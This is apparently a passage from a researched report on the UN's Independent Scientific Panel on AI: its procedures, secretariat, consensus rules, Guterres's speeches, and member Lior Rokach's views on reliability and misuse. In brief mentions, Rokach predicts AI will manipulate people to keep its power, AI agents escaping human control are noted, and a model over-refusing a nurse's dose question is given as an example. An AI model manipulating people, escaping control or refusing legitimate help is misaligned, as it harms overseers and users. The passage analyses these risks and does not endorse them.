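Most of the public information about how the panel works comes from a single meeting on 19 June, when Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly in New York for nearly three hours. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, encouraged delegates to "ask the difficult questions". Each delegate had three minutes, or five if speaking for a group of countries, before the microphone cut out. Algeria's delegate was cut off while asking the first of two questions.

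By then the members had approved the text of their report, but the governments had seen only an outline. South Korea asked to see the report before the Global Dialogue, and the panel published it on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Governments could therefore ask questions about the first report but had no chance to change it.

### Seven working groups

Bengio told the Assembly that the members had formed seven working groups. The whole panel chose the subjects, looking for those that mattered most to policymakers:

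1. AI science, including recent advances and where the technology may go next
2. Uses of AI in society, such as in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic effects, including those on labour, productivity and development
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability, including capacity-building

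The longest chapter of the July report sets out its findings under the same seven subjects. The AI divide, the issue that developing countries raised most often, has no group of its own but is relevant to several, especially the third and the seventh.

Members ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought they could contribute most. This placed people in subjects they knew, but it could not make up for the panel's shortage of economists. Bengio did not give the groups' sizes, but an even split would have put five or six people in each, which is few for a subject as wide as "security, systems and the environment".

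Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule, made sure drafts circulated, and raised problems at the weekly plenary, a meeting of the whole panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the text, and another member often presented the group's work.

The members also agreed unanimously that any of them could read another group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow its decisions. The rule was sensible because the groups' subjects overlap. Research on chatbots that harm teenagers, for instance, could belong to the health, human rights or child safety group. Members who read other groups' drafts could notice when two groups were covering the same studies or drawing opposite conclusions from them. A member who distrusted another group's conclusions could also argue about them at its meetings before they reached the plenary.

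Most members had two or three meetings a week, unpaid and on top of their other jobs. According to the United Nations, the panel held more than 60 virtual meetings before the report came out.

### The Madrid meeting

The members' first in-person meeting opened on 22 April in the lower house of the Spanish parliament. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez gave a speech, and Guterres joined by video. On the day of the vote in February, Spain had offered to host the members, the United Nations reported.

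Sánchez used the occasion to argue for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release from his office. He said that a small group of companies was deciding where AI would go, and he compared their power to colonialism and oligarchy. The panel is not allowed to recommend policy, so it was slightly awkward for its host to open by telling it which policy he favoured. Still, the members did not have to agree with him, and he made his case publicly, which is less worrying than doing so in private. IE University, a private university in Madrid, also hosted members for a working dinner and academic exchange.

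The members used the three-day plenary to discuss the structure and scope of the report, which was due in less than three months. They also set up what Bengio called an "agile" editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group made urgent editorial decisions, helped the working groups communicate and picked up tasks that nobody else was doing. It met weekly, and any panel member could attend.

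This small group may have had more influence than Bengio's modest description suggests. Urgent editorial decisions near a deadline can include what to cut and which findings to put in the summary, the only part many ministers will read. Bengio did not name the volunteers. Their meetings were open to other members, but this limited the group's power only if those members had time to attend.

Bengio called the Madrid meeting an "unequivocal success" and asked governments to pay for more like it.

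Bengio said it was clear from the beginning that the panel's first report could not be comprehensive. The UN had announced it as the "inaugural annual report", but the members called it preliminary and plan to publish in 2027 what Bengio described as the first annual report. Calling it preliminary lowered expectations, and the Global Dialogue still had a report to discuss in July.

For the months in between, Ressa listed thematic briefs that the panel had discussed, on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. Others might cover AI in space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets. The European Union proposed nine topics, including education, cybersecurity and jobs, and the two lists overlapped mainly on the environment and children. The United Kingdom asked how the panel would choose between research questions over its three-year term, but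 neither co-chair answered at the meeting.

### The secretariat

The secretariat may not direct the panel's scientific work, but the UN says it provides logistical and administrative help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". That is a broader role than the purely practical one that Oweke says governments had in mind.

The July report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine of them, including Gill, work for the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution, helped with editing and drafting. The other nine were rapporteurs: three from UNESCO, two each from the ITU and the UN human rights office, and one each from the UN's industrial development agency and its peacekeeping department.

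The panel arranged for its three drafters to answer to it on the content and language of its reports, and to their university on administrative matters. This is meant to prevent a UN manager from telling a drafter to soften a paragraph. The United Nations describes no such arrangement for the nine rapporteurs and doesn't explain what they did. Rapporteurs often just take notes and summarise discussions, so their influence may have been small. But most of them came from agencies with their own AI programmes, and governments were wary of that kind of UN involvement.

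Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden called for a stricter separation, a "clear firewall", between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because the office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy mandate (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, 2026). Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel. The researchers were concerned that outsiders cannot check whether the staff interfere, though they did not accuse the staff of doing so.

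Ressa told the Assembly that the people who support the panel have clear and limited roles, and that the panel strictly limits who can enter its meetings and see its documents. The United Kingdom asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting, but the co-chairs did not explain this at the meeting. Mila, Bengio's institute, later announced that several members of its community had contributed to the report. The report's credits cover panel members, donors and UN staff, so a reader cannot tell what Mila's people did. It is reasonable for a co-chair to get help from colleagues, and the heads of large assessments usually need it, but the credits should name the people who helped.

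### How the members reach agreement

The members write the text together. Ressa said that any of them can challenge the wording, add evidence or register that they cannot support a formulation, and "that dissent stays visible". Bengio said that they look for consensus, agree to disagree in some cases, and sometimes keep to points that have a "sufficient majority". He did not say how large that majority has to be.

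In Madrid the panel discussed what to do if one member tried to hold up the whole report over a conclusion they disliked. It decided to give all members time at the end to read the full text and decide whether to sign off on it. If anyone refused, the panel would state the disagreement at the end of the report and publish it anyway. According to Bengio, nobody refused to sign the first report.

So no member has a veto. The rule avoids the IPCC's trouble with single objectors and offers some protection against government pressure. A government could perhaps pressure a member into refusing to sign, but it could not stop publication, and the refusal would be public.

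Smaller disagreements are much harder to see. In the report's disclaimer, the members call the text a "broad consensus" and say that nobody has to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". They do not say which points divided them or how many people objected. When Ressa said that dissent stays visible, she may have meant that the other members could see it during the drafting.

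Tucker and colleagues object that the report plays down scientific disagreement, which the panel is supposed to document along with consensus. They have a good point. The report usefully lists questions on which evidence is thin or forecasts diverge, but it doesn't show how far the panel's own members disagreed. A minister who reads that a risk is serious cannot tell whether 39 members thought so or 25.

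Ressa told the Assembly that "consensus has a cost". When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She asked governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning that many members were more worried than the text suggests.

That would be strictly true if every member had to accept every sentence, because the least worried member could then block any stronger warning. But under the procedure Bengio described, a majority can keep a warning that some members think is exaggerated. Negotiation can also weaken hopeful claims. Ressa herself said that the debate ran "from risks to opportunities" and that members from the Global South pushed the panel to look for opportunities. She is probably right about the most alarming forecasts, which are the hardest to get 40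 people to endorse, but her remark does not reliably describe every line of the report.

She also said that differences between nations were not the hardest part. Members from rival countries found it "remarkably easy" to agree on most issues, although there were "moments of hair-tearing frustration". She estimated that the panel had roughly a month to argue about the content. With so little time, members may have reached some of that agreement by leaving difficult questions for later.

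### What the panel has published about its methods

In February the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on their procedures and publish them. By June they had agreed on a good part of them, including how to divide the writing and how to handle a member who would not sign.

Their use of evidence is less clear. Neither co-chair explained how the members search for studies, which ones they exclude, or how much weight they give to a company's tests of its own model compared with an outside laboratory's. Companies produce much of the data in this field, so two careful groups with different rules for handling evidence could reach different conclusions. The first report also seems to have had no formal outside review. Bengio spoke only of "potentially" setting up a way to consult experts beyond the panel.

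The panel has published little about how it works. On 19 June the United Kingdom asked whether the methodology would be public. The co-chairs did not answer at the meeting, although Baerbock had said that they could reply to questions in writing later. On 1 July the menu of the panel's website listed pages for the report, the members, a timeline, an FAQ and resources, but none for rules of procedure. The report describes the process in a short passage that gives the number of meetings but little about what happened in them. The fullest description is still Bengio's speech to the Assembly, though the UN's automatic transcript of that meeting contains errors, including one in his name.

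Bengio's other report shows that the panel could have done better. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out its principles and procedures in February 2024, three months before its interim version appeared. One principle was that the process should be open and publicly known, except where governments had to keep matters confidential. The United Kingdom was therefore asking the UN panel to do what the UK had already done, and Bengio, the panel's co-chair, had a model to work from.

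The shortage of time explains some of the delay, but a document with the rules Bengio described would fill only two or three pages. Readers could use it to check whether the panel follows the rules, and members could cite it if a government or company complained about a finding. Tucker and colleagues asked for such a document and wanted it to include the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority views.

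They also want the panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. The case for publishing full records is weaker. Some members live under governments that might punish them for what they say, and others might avoid criticising an employer if their words were published. The panel could publish summaries without names, which would show how it settled an argument without exposing the people who took part.

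## What Guterres asked of the panel

Guterres, an engineer by training and a former prime minister of Portugal, drew on both backgrounds when he addressed the panel on 3 March. He told the members that he shared their conviction that facts matter, and that as a politician he had seen what happens without them. The speech is short and mostly ceremonial, but it includes an argument about why governments need a scientific panel on AI and what they could do with its findings.

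### The argument of the address

Guterres began with how fast AI was developing. When he mentioned AI in his first speech to open the General Assembly, in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. He said AI was now advancing "at lightning speed" and the world would never again move this slowly. The panel was therefore in "a race against time", according to the text published by the United Nations.

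He gave no figures for this in March, but in July, when he summarised the panel's report for the Global Dialogue, he said the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). His prediction that AI will never slow down is much harder to support, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even at a steady pace, companies will have replaced many of the systems covered in a yearly report by the time the next one appears.

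His second claim was that no country, company or field of research can see the full picture alone. This is fair, since a company may know a great deal about what its model can do and very little about how it affects schools in Kenya. Forty people from 37 countries can combine more of this knowledge. But they work from existing research, so they cannot assess test results or accidents that a company keeps to itself. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that in November Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. That would make some of the missing information available.

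Guterres then said he had seen "how quickly fear can take hold when facts are missing or distorted", and how trust then breaks down and division deepens. With geopolitical tensions rising, he wanted a shared understanding of AI based on science, not ideology. He is right that rumours can spread fear, but accurate facts can frighten people too. A good report on a dangerous technology may leave its readers more worried than before, though it can at least help them worry about the right things.

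Guterres expected the panel's work to take governments from arguing over rival claims to agreeing on the facts, and from there to "workable solutions". By "solutions" he meant effective guardrails, innovation for the common good and stronger international cooperation. He had given nearly the same list on 4 February, when he announced his nominees, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

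Guterres's last point was that the members would give assessments "independent of any Government, company or institution, including the United Nations". Almost immediately afterwards, he introduced the UN officials whose agencies would staff the secretariat. The panel can still be independent of the UN if these staff only provide support, but Guterres did not say how anyone would ensure that.

### The version in the Daily Tribune

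On 8 March the Daily Tribune, a newspaper in the Philippines, published excerpts from the 3 March speech under the Secretary-General's name (Guterres, in *AI panel races against time*). The piece looks like an opinion article, but a note at the end identifies its source. The paper cut some passages, broke up the paragraphs and added a few words to explain whom he was addressing. The piece contains no new argument, and Guterres does not seem to have written a separate opinion article about the panel that week.

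The Tribune had also combined two of Guterres's February statements, his speech at the New Delhi summit and his statement on the panel's appointment, under the headline *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*.

One of the cuts in March changed the emphasis. The Tribune's version ends with the promise of independence and omits the passage about UN staff that followed, so a reader in Manila would have learned that the panel was independent of the UN, but not that the UN would run its secretariat. UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* also reported the promise without mentioning the staffing.

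### Guardrails from a panel that cannot prescribe them

Guterres hoped the panel's work would lead to guardrails, but the resolution requires that work to be non-prescriptive. Out of context, the line about "workable solutions" sounds like a request for something the members aren't allowed to provide.

Guterres seems to have been describing a division of labour in which decision-makers get from facts to solutions and the panel only helps them. He also contrasted the panel with the earlier Advisory Body, whose work was "policy-oriented", and called the panel's science a foundation "that others can build on". In New Delhi on 20 February he had said, "Science informs, but humans decide", according to Digital Watch.

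The members can also say a lot about guardrails without recommending any. For instance, they can report what happened in countries that made a safety test compulsory, and a minister who wants fewer accidents can use that evidence to decide whether to require one.

This means Guterres did not contradict the mandate, but someone still has to turn the panel's evidence into rules, and neither of the two new bodies has that job. In July he said the panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction". However, the Dialogue can only discuss, and GDN Online reported that the Geneva meeting was not meant to produce a treaty.

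Guterres sometimes made the division hard to see. On 1 July he appeared with the co-chairs at the release of the panel's first report and drew "a single lesson" from it: without shared rules, each advance in AI would leave governments and the public with less influence over the result. He told governments, "Do not wait." He then left the room "in full respect for the Panel's independence" so that Bengio and Ressa could present the findings, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

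Guterres was considerate to leave, but he had already told reporters what the findings meant for policy. As a politician, he is free to draw his own conclusions. But a government that rejects his conclusion, as the United States probably would, may trust the report less because of it.

Journalists had mixed up the two roles before. In February, *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026), an AFP story carried by Arab News, reported that the panel itself aimed to "make human control a technical reality". In the transcript, Guterres calls this "our goal" and does not mention the panel in that passage. He probably meant the UN, or everyone in the room.

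### Peace and security without military AI

Guterres told the members that AI would shape "peace and security, human rights and sustainable development", the UN's three main areas of work. Peace and security is an odd subject for the panel because its mandate covers only non-military AI.

In Guterres's defence, many threats to peace are civilian. On 24 November he spoke to the Security Council about the dangers of unregulated AI, including disinformation. He argued that warring sides will not make peace if they cannot even agree on the facts, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The panel's members can study the chatbots and image generators that produce such falsehoods, and how criminals use commercial models to break into hospital computers, without examining a weapon. Guterres did not ask them to examine weapons in March.

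But the panel's mandate excludes military AI, the subject on which Guterres has campaigned hardest. He wants international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. The first danger he described to the Security Council was armies' use of AI to choose targets on the battlefield. He also called putting AI into the command systems for nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe". The panel cannot tell governments how often a targeting system picks the wrong person, although this information would be useful to diplomats negotiating a ban.

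Guterres acknowledged this in Geneva in July, when he said that the Global Dialogue was about civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. This overlap gives the panel's members a partial way around the problem. If they report that a general-purpose model has become much better at recognising objects in video, generals will learn something from it, even if every study in the report is civilian.

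In the same November speech, Guterres described the panel to the Security Council as a body that gives all countries the same evidence. That is fair for its work on jobs or child safety, but governments will have to get evidence on weapons elsewhere, and the countries with the most advanced armies will have far more of it than the rest.

### Whether shared facts lead to agreement

Most of what Guterres hoped for depends on the idea that governments will agree more easily on what to do if they accept the same facts. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, defended this idea at the New Delhi session on 20 February, saying that people often disagree about a solution because they lack a common understanding of the problem.

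Anne Bouverot, France's envoy for AI, gave an example at the same session. Governments may need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI is going to eliminate jobs, but they need training programmes if it will mostly change them. Ministers who disagree about basic income may do so because they expect AI to affect jobs differently, and better evidence could bring them closer.

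Climate change is the obvious test, and the record is mixed. Governments adopted a climate treaty only two years after the IPCC published its first report in 1990, which is quick by UN standards and supports Guterres's view. Since then, governments have repeatedly approved IPCC summaries, but annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on cutting emissions, but never ratified it, and it has withdrawn twice from the 2015 Paris Agreement.

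Most governments have long accepted that the planet is warming. They still argue about who should cut emissions, how fast, and who should pay, and no temperature record can settle that. Without the IPCC, emissions might have grown even more, and small island states would certainly have had a weaker case in the talks. But 36 years of its science did not make the countries with the most to lose from cutting emissions willing to do so.

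Bengio told the New Delhi session that AI researchers, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or even on how to interpret the existing research. He compared the worst AI risks to climate tipping points, thresholds past which a change may be very hard to reverse. Nobody has enough past evidence to be sure that a particular risk will occur, but he thought policymakers should still pay attention because the harm could be catastrophic.

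A panel can therefore usefully give governments an agreed account of what nobody knows yet. However, one government may take that uncertainty as a reason to be careful, and another as a reason to carry on until somebody proves there is a danger.

Well-informed people can disagree widely about AI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to an Al Jazeera story that the Dominican Republic Post reprinted as *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). All five know far more about AI than most ministers do, and their disagreement probably has more to do with money and appetite for risk than with missing facts.

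Shared facts are most useful where every country gains from using the same answer. As an example, Guterres said in New Delhi that if governments agree on how to test AI systems and measure their risks, a start-up there can sell its product around the world without meeting a different standard in each market. He called this moving "from philosophical debates to technical coordination". Once a common test exists, few governments have much reason to abandon it.

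The panel could plausibly help governments settle on common tests, but it is much less likely to persuade the leading countries to slow down. The United States and China could agree completely about the dangers of a new model, and each might still prefer that the other be the one to stop. Better evidence would make both more worried, but it would not make them trust each other.

Even good evidence can call for different policies in different countries. Soumya Swaminathan, formerly chief scientist of the World Health Organization, recalled in New Delhi that some of the organization's advice during the Covid-19 pandemic suited rich countries but not poor ones. Later, in November, Guterres asked countries to build a shared understanding of the risks while allowing national approaches to differ, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

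### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

In February Guterres presented the panel as beneficial to nearly everyone. "Less hype, less fear," he told the New Delhi session, and he described science-based governance as "an accelerator for solutions" that would give businesses clarity. In his main speech at the summit, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) dates to 19 February, he said a few rich countries or billionaires should not decide the future of AI. He also asked for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion.

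By July, Guterres was more alarmed. He told the Global Dialogue that the world was running an experiment on its own societies without a plan or anyone's consent. He wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems, and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge. Companies would have to test any system that children can access, under independent oversight, and stop it from producing sexual images of children. The system would also have to connect a child in distress with a person who could help. The panel itself may not make policy demands like these.

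On 17 July, Guterres made the argument about concentrated power again at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where China's president, Xi Jinping, was his host. He said that a technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity", in a speech reported in UN News' *Guterres* (2026).

Guterres had earlier asked for less fear, but by September he was listing "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats to the world, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He said governments could not ignore warnings from the people who build AI, some of whom wanted a pause. But he did not think pauses would work if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A laboratory that pauses alone falls behind, and nobody can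 tell whether a rival that promised to pause has done so.

This went further than the March speech. For a pause to hold, each side needs facts about what the other is doing as well as shared facts about AI. Six days later, Guterres told the General Assembly that the main threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*).

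He made his most specific request on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries that could not afford to apply it would get help. Much of this was already in his July speech, but the deadline was new, as was the proposal to put independent oversight of advanced models into a single global framework.

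To make his case, Guterres cited the panel's finding that safeguards were trailing behind what AI systems could do, and a brief on capacity-building that it had published the day before. He had described this sequence in March, with the panel providing the facts and a politician arguing for the solution. But the panel could not do the oversight itself under its present rules, because its members summarise research and do not inspect models.

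The summit asked for less than Guterres did. Its joint call was for governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). That is probably more realistic. Governments took eleven months to go from promising the panel in the Global Digital Compact to adopting its rules, even though the panel only writes reports. A framework that lets outsiders examine the most valuable products of American and Chinese companies will be much harder to negotiate, especially while the White House rejects global governance of AI.

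Guterres's term ends in December 2026, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise the next secretary-general that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

Two other leaders at the summit relied more on buying power than on evidence. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before selling in a country's market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the right to cut off a foreign company's AI models in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so an AI company could refuse and lose little income. Refusing would be harder if dozens of countries made the same demand together.

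## Lior Rokach's priorities for AI safety

Lior Rokach, the panel's Israeli member, said in the week of the first meeting that he would press for AI that "operates according to its design" and for "a control system that will prevent unintended harm". JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs, reported his remarks in *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*.

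Rokach is a professor at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, where he used to chair the department of software and information systems. He works on machine learning and data mining, the search for useful patterns in large amounts of data. He has co-founded four AI companies and holds more than 20 patents, according to JNS's *Israeli computer scientist tapped for UN panel on artificial intelligence*. Two of the patents on his faculty page are closely related to issues he wanted to raise at the UN. One covers detecting faulty sensors in autonomous machines, and the other covers catching people who misuse data inside an organisation.

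JNS did not report what kind of control system he had in mind. In engineering, a control system measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. A medical version might check every drug an AI system recommends against the patient's allergies and send doubtful cases to a doctor. Checking medical advice is harder than controlling temperature because a thermostat is set to the right temperature, while a program that checks medical advice needs a way to determine the right advice. In their July report, published by the United Nations, the panel's members called assessing whether AI systems work as intended an "open challenge".

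### Two problems that need different fixes

Rokach's first concern was reliability. He gave the example of a person who uploads an electronic health record and needs the right medication recommendation. The patient, the doctor and the developer all want the recommendation to be correct, and the risk is that the system makes a mistake.

He also worried about deliberate misuse of AI "in the hands of the wrong people", who could use it for terrorism or cybercrime. In these cases the harm comes from the user's aims, even though the system may be working perfectly.

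In an opinion article from the spring, Rokach calls the first problem "AI safety" and the second "AI security" (Rokach, in *'AI tsunami is here'*). Other researchers often use "safety" for both. The latest International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction in clearer words, separating "malfunctions" from "malicious use". It defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. By that definition, a chatbot that writes a fraudster a convincing fake letter from his victim's bank is reliable, because it does what its user intended.

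This is why solving one problem doesn't necessarily solve the other. If a company halves the number of factual errors its model makes, both patients and criminals get better advice. Training the model to refuse questions about poisons hinders poisoners but doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong dose. It could even make the model less reliable, for instance if the model also refuses to tell a nurse how much of a drug is dangerous.

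The two problems also need different tests. Doctors can check a model's answers to a thousand ordinary medical questions and work out how often it is wrong. That error rate is useful because the next patient will probably resemble the earlier ones. It is much less useful for assessing misuse, because one person who gets real help with a weapon could do more harm than thousands of wrong answers to ordinary medical questions.

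Rokach told JNS that it was very easy to get around the safeguards on AI models. He was probably too pessimistic, since Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more difficult, though people can still do it. Some of the best protection against misuse is outside the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software companies can fix flaws before criminals find them, although neither measure would help Rokach's patient.

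The two problems overlap. An outsider can deliberately make an AI system malfunction, and a hospital that had tested its system only on honest questions might not notice until a patient got the wrong drug. Some measures help with both problems, such as monitoring a system after its release and reporting incidents. AI agents that escape human control don't fit neatly into either category, because their own behaviour may cause harm that no user intended.

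### How often AI gets medical facts wrong

The evidence supports Rokach's concern about reliability, though the numbers are less precise than they appear. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They don't say which models the researchers tested or how hard the questions were. "Potentially harmful" also covers answers that a sensible patient would ignore or a pharmacist would catch. Their report uses evidence published before December 2025 and notes that many kinds of failure have become less common, so newer models may do better.

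The same report notes that leading models can pass medical exams, but an exam question normally includes every fact needed to answer it. Real patients forget to mention the blood thinner they have taken for years, or describe the wrong symptom first, and a model that never asks about these things can give a standard answer that doesn't fit the patient.

The panel's July report includes a more encouraging result. An AI assistant in one country's national health app reached 93% diagnostic accuracy in triage, the first sorting of patients by what they need. A comparable foreign system reached 85%, so the local one made less than half as many mistakes. The panel argues from this that developers should adapt medical AI to the place where people will use it, and a gap that large is good support. But the panel doesn't name the country, the number of patients in the test or the error rate of nurses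 doing the same job. Without the nurses' error rate, nobody can tell whether the app made patients safer.

Language can make the errors much worse. Tigrinya has between 7 and 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the panel, machine translation into or out of Tigrinya has turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A model could read a mistranslated health record perfectly and still recommend a treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have.

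AI systems' general knowledge is uneven too. In his article, Rokach wrote that AI systems were 79% accurate on questions about American culture and 12% accurate on questions about Ethiopian culture. He didn't give a source or name the systems, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Bengio and colleagues discuss SimpleQA Verified, a test of how reliably models recall the answers to short factual questions. They found that even leading models gave confident wrong answers at "significant rates".

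The panel's explanation for this comes from an article co-written by panel member Bernhard Schölkopf. In learning to predict the next piece of text, a language model also learns how to change a sentence while keeping it fluent, for example by swapping one name for another. These changes usually preserve the grammar but are far less likely to preserve the facts. If a model replaces one drug with another in a sentence about doses, the new sentence will read just as well, but following it could kill someone. Patients can therefore infer almost nothing about the accuracy of the advice from its confident tone.

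Developers can reduce these errors by having the model check a trusted database before it answers, or by training it further on factual accuracy. A drug database would stop a model from inventing a medicine, but the model could still misread the patient's record. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods yet makes models reliable enough for critical fields such as medicine.

Any control system Rokach would accept would probably leave the final decision to a person, but the panel warns that human review does not automatically improve outcomes. A tired doctor who has seen the software get 50 prescriptions right may not look closely at the next one. Still, the panel cites studies in Kenya in which AI support for health workers improved outcomes, so imperfect systems can be useful when trained people use them.

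Rokach's aim of making AI work "according to its design" is also hard to apply to general chatbots, because they lack the clear purpose that lets a regulator test, for example, a program built to detect eye disease. People still ask chatbots about their chest pains, and the panel reports that about one in four chatbot conversations concern health or wellness. It wants guardrails to stop people from accidentally using general chatbots for clinical decisions, and it considers specialised systems easier to govern. For Rokach's patient, the safest design may be a chatbot that declines to choose the drug and tells the patient whom to ask.

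### Red flags in real time

Rokach told JNS that the panel should monitor AI in real time and "raise red flags in a timely manner". Ben-Gurion University likewise described the panel as a global "early warning system" when it announced his appointment. The resolution does not include early warning among the members' duties, so they would be choosing to take it on.

Real-time monitoring would be hard for 40 unpaid people. The International AI Safety Report had more than 100 contributors and still covered evidence only up to about two months before publication. That gap is short for a scientific assessment but long enough for a company to release a new model.

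A later warning can still be useful, because many health ministries may first hear of a finding when the panel repeats it in plain language a few months after the technical paper.

### An Israeli member who does not represent Israel

Rokach heard about the call for candidates from Israel's foreign ministry. He said the ministry stressed why he should apply "even if the U.N. and Israel have had some friction lately". But he said he doesn't speak for the state: "I'm an Israeli, but I'm not a candidate that came from the Israeli government."

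Both statements can be true, because a ministry can encourage someone to apply without nominating them. His university announced him as "Israel's sole representative", but the rule is that members serve in a personal capacity, so Rokach's version is right. The university's mistake is easy to make, and foreign diplomats may well make it too.

He has had other links to the state. According to his faculty page, he served in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and the past funders of his research include Israel's defence ministry and companies such as Intel and IBM. A cybersecurity specialist is likely to have worked with the military, and these links don't make him a government spokesman. But governments hostile to Israel may doubt his independence whatever he writes, so the panel has good reason to show the evidence behind each finding.

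Rokach nevertheless thinks it is critical for Israel to have a place on the panel. He told JNS that the country has exceptional talent but is too small to compete for the "massive computer resources" of the United States and China. According to the panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%.

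JNS doesn't explain how a seat would help with this. The most plausible argument is that a country that can't train the most advanced models depends on foreign companies to tell it what those models can do. A scientist on the panel can question the companies' claims and help decide which risks the panel studies. Israel has one member and the United States has two, so the gap between them is far smaller on the panel than in computing power.

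The argument has limits, because a seat doesn't give a country computing power, and every government receives the same report whether or not one of its citizens helped write it. If a small country needs a seat because it lacks computing power, the case is even stronger for many of the 156 UN member states that have no citizen on the panel. Most of them have far fewer AI researchers than Israel.

### The "AI tsunami" article

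Rokach developed these views in an opinion article for The Jerusalem Post, which a fundraising group for his university summarised on 8 May (Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The AI Tsunami is Here* (2026)). He compares AI to a tsunami because he expects it to affect nearly every profession and to keep changing them, whereas earlier industrial shifts disrupted work once.

Much of the article is about risk. Like Bengio and colleagues, Rokach describes AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning a system can match experts at one task and fail at another that looks simple. His examples of misuse are more alarming than those he gave JNS and include untraceable biological weapons. He notes that leading models have matched or beaten human experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. That is a serious finding, but Bengio and colleagues caution that researchers still know little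 about how much such abilities would help someone make a weapon. Rokach also predicts that AI systems will "inevitably" learn to manipulate people to keep their power, a much firmer claim than the evidence on loss of control supports.

He is more hopeful about jobs. He mentions the economist Daron Acemoglu, who warns of job losses and growing inequality, but also cites the Jevons paradox: making something cheaper to produce can increase demand so much that the total work or resources used go up. If AI halves the number of engineers needed to build a program, engineering jobs will still grow as long as customers order more than twice as many programs.

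That could happen, but Rokach moves too quickly from this possibility to calling AI a "cognitive amplifier" that "is not replacing human workers". Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, which supports his view. But they also found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. A senior engineer who supervises several AI agents may become more productive while the company stops hiring the juniors who used to do that work.

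Rokach advises Israel to invest heavily in AI education at every level, since it can't match the superpowers in computing. He wants students to learn to use AI without losing the skills that education is supposed to give them. He praises a new accelerated track for undergraduate AI programmes and two AI institutes at Ben-Gurion, which together have about 30 faculty members. His own university would gain from this spending, though that doesn't make it bad advice. Rokach was free to give Israel this advice under his own name, which the panel could not have done.

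## Adji Bousso Dieng's warning of "digital colonisation" in Africa

Rokach wanted Israel to have a place on the panel partly because the country cannot match the computing power of the United States and China. Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese computer scientist at Princeton University, has a similar worry about Africa. In spring 2026 she told Radio France Internationale (RFI), a French public broadcaster, that Africa needs to develop its own AI or risk depending on others. Her example was companies that go to Kenya to have data labelled for AI training. She said the workers often earn little and may see traumatic material, and called this "a form of digital colonisation", according to the extract in Capital Ethiopia's *AI is fuelling the ‘Digital Colonisation’ of Africa, warns UN Scientist*.

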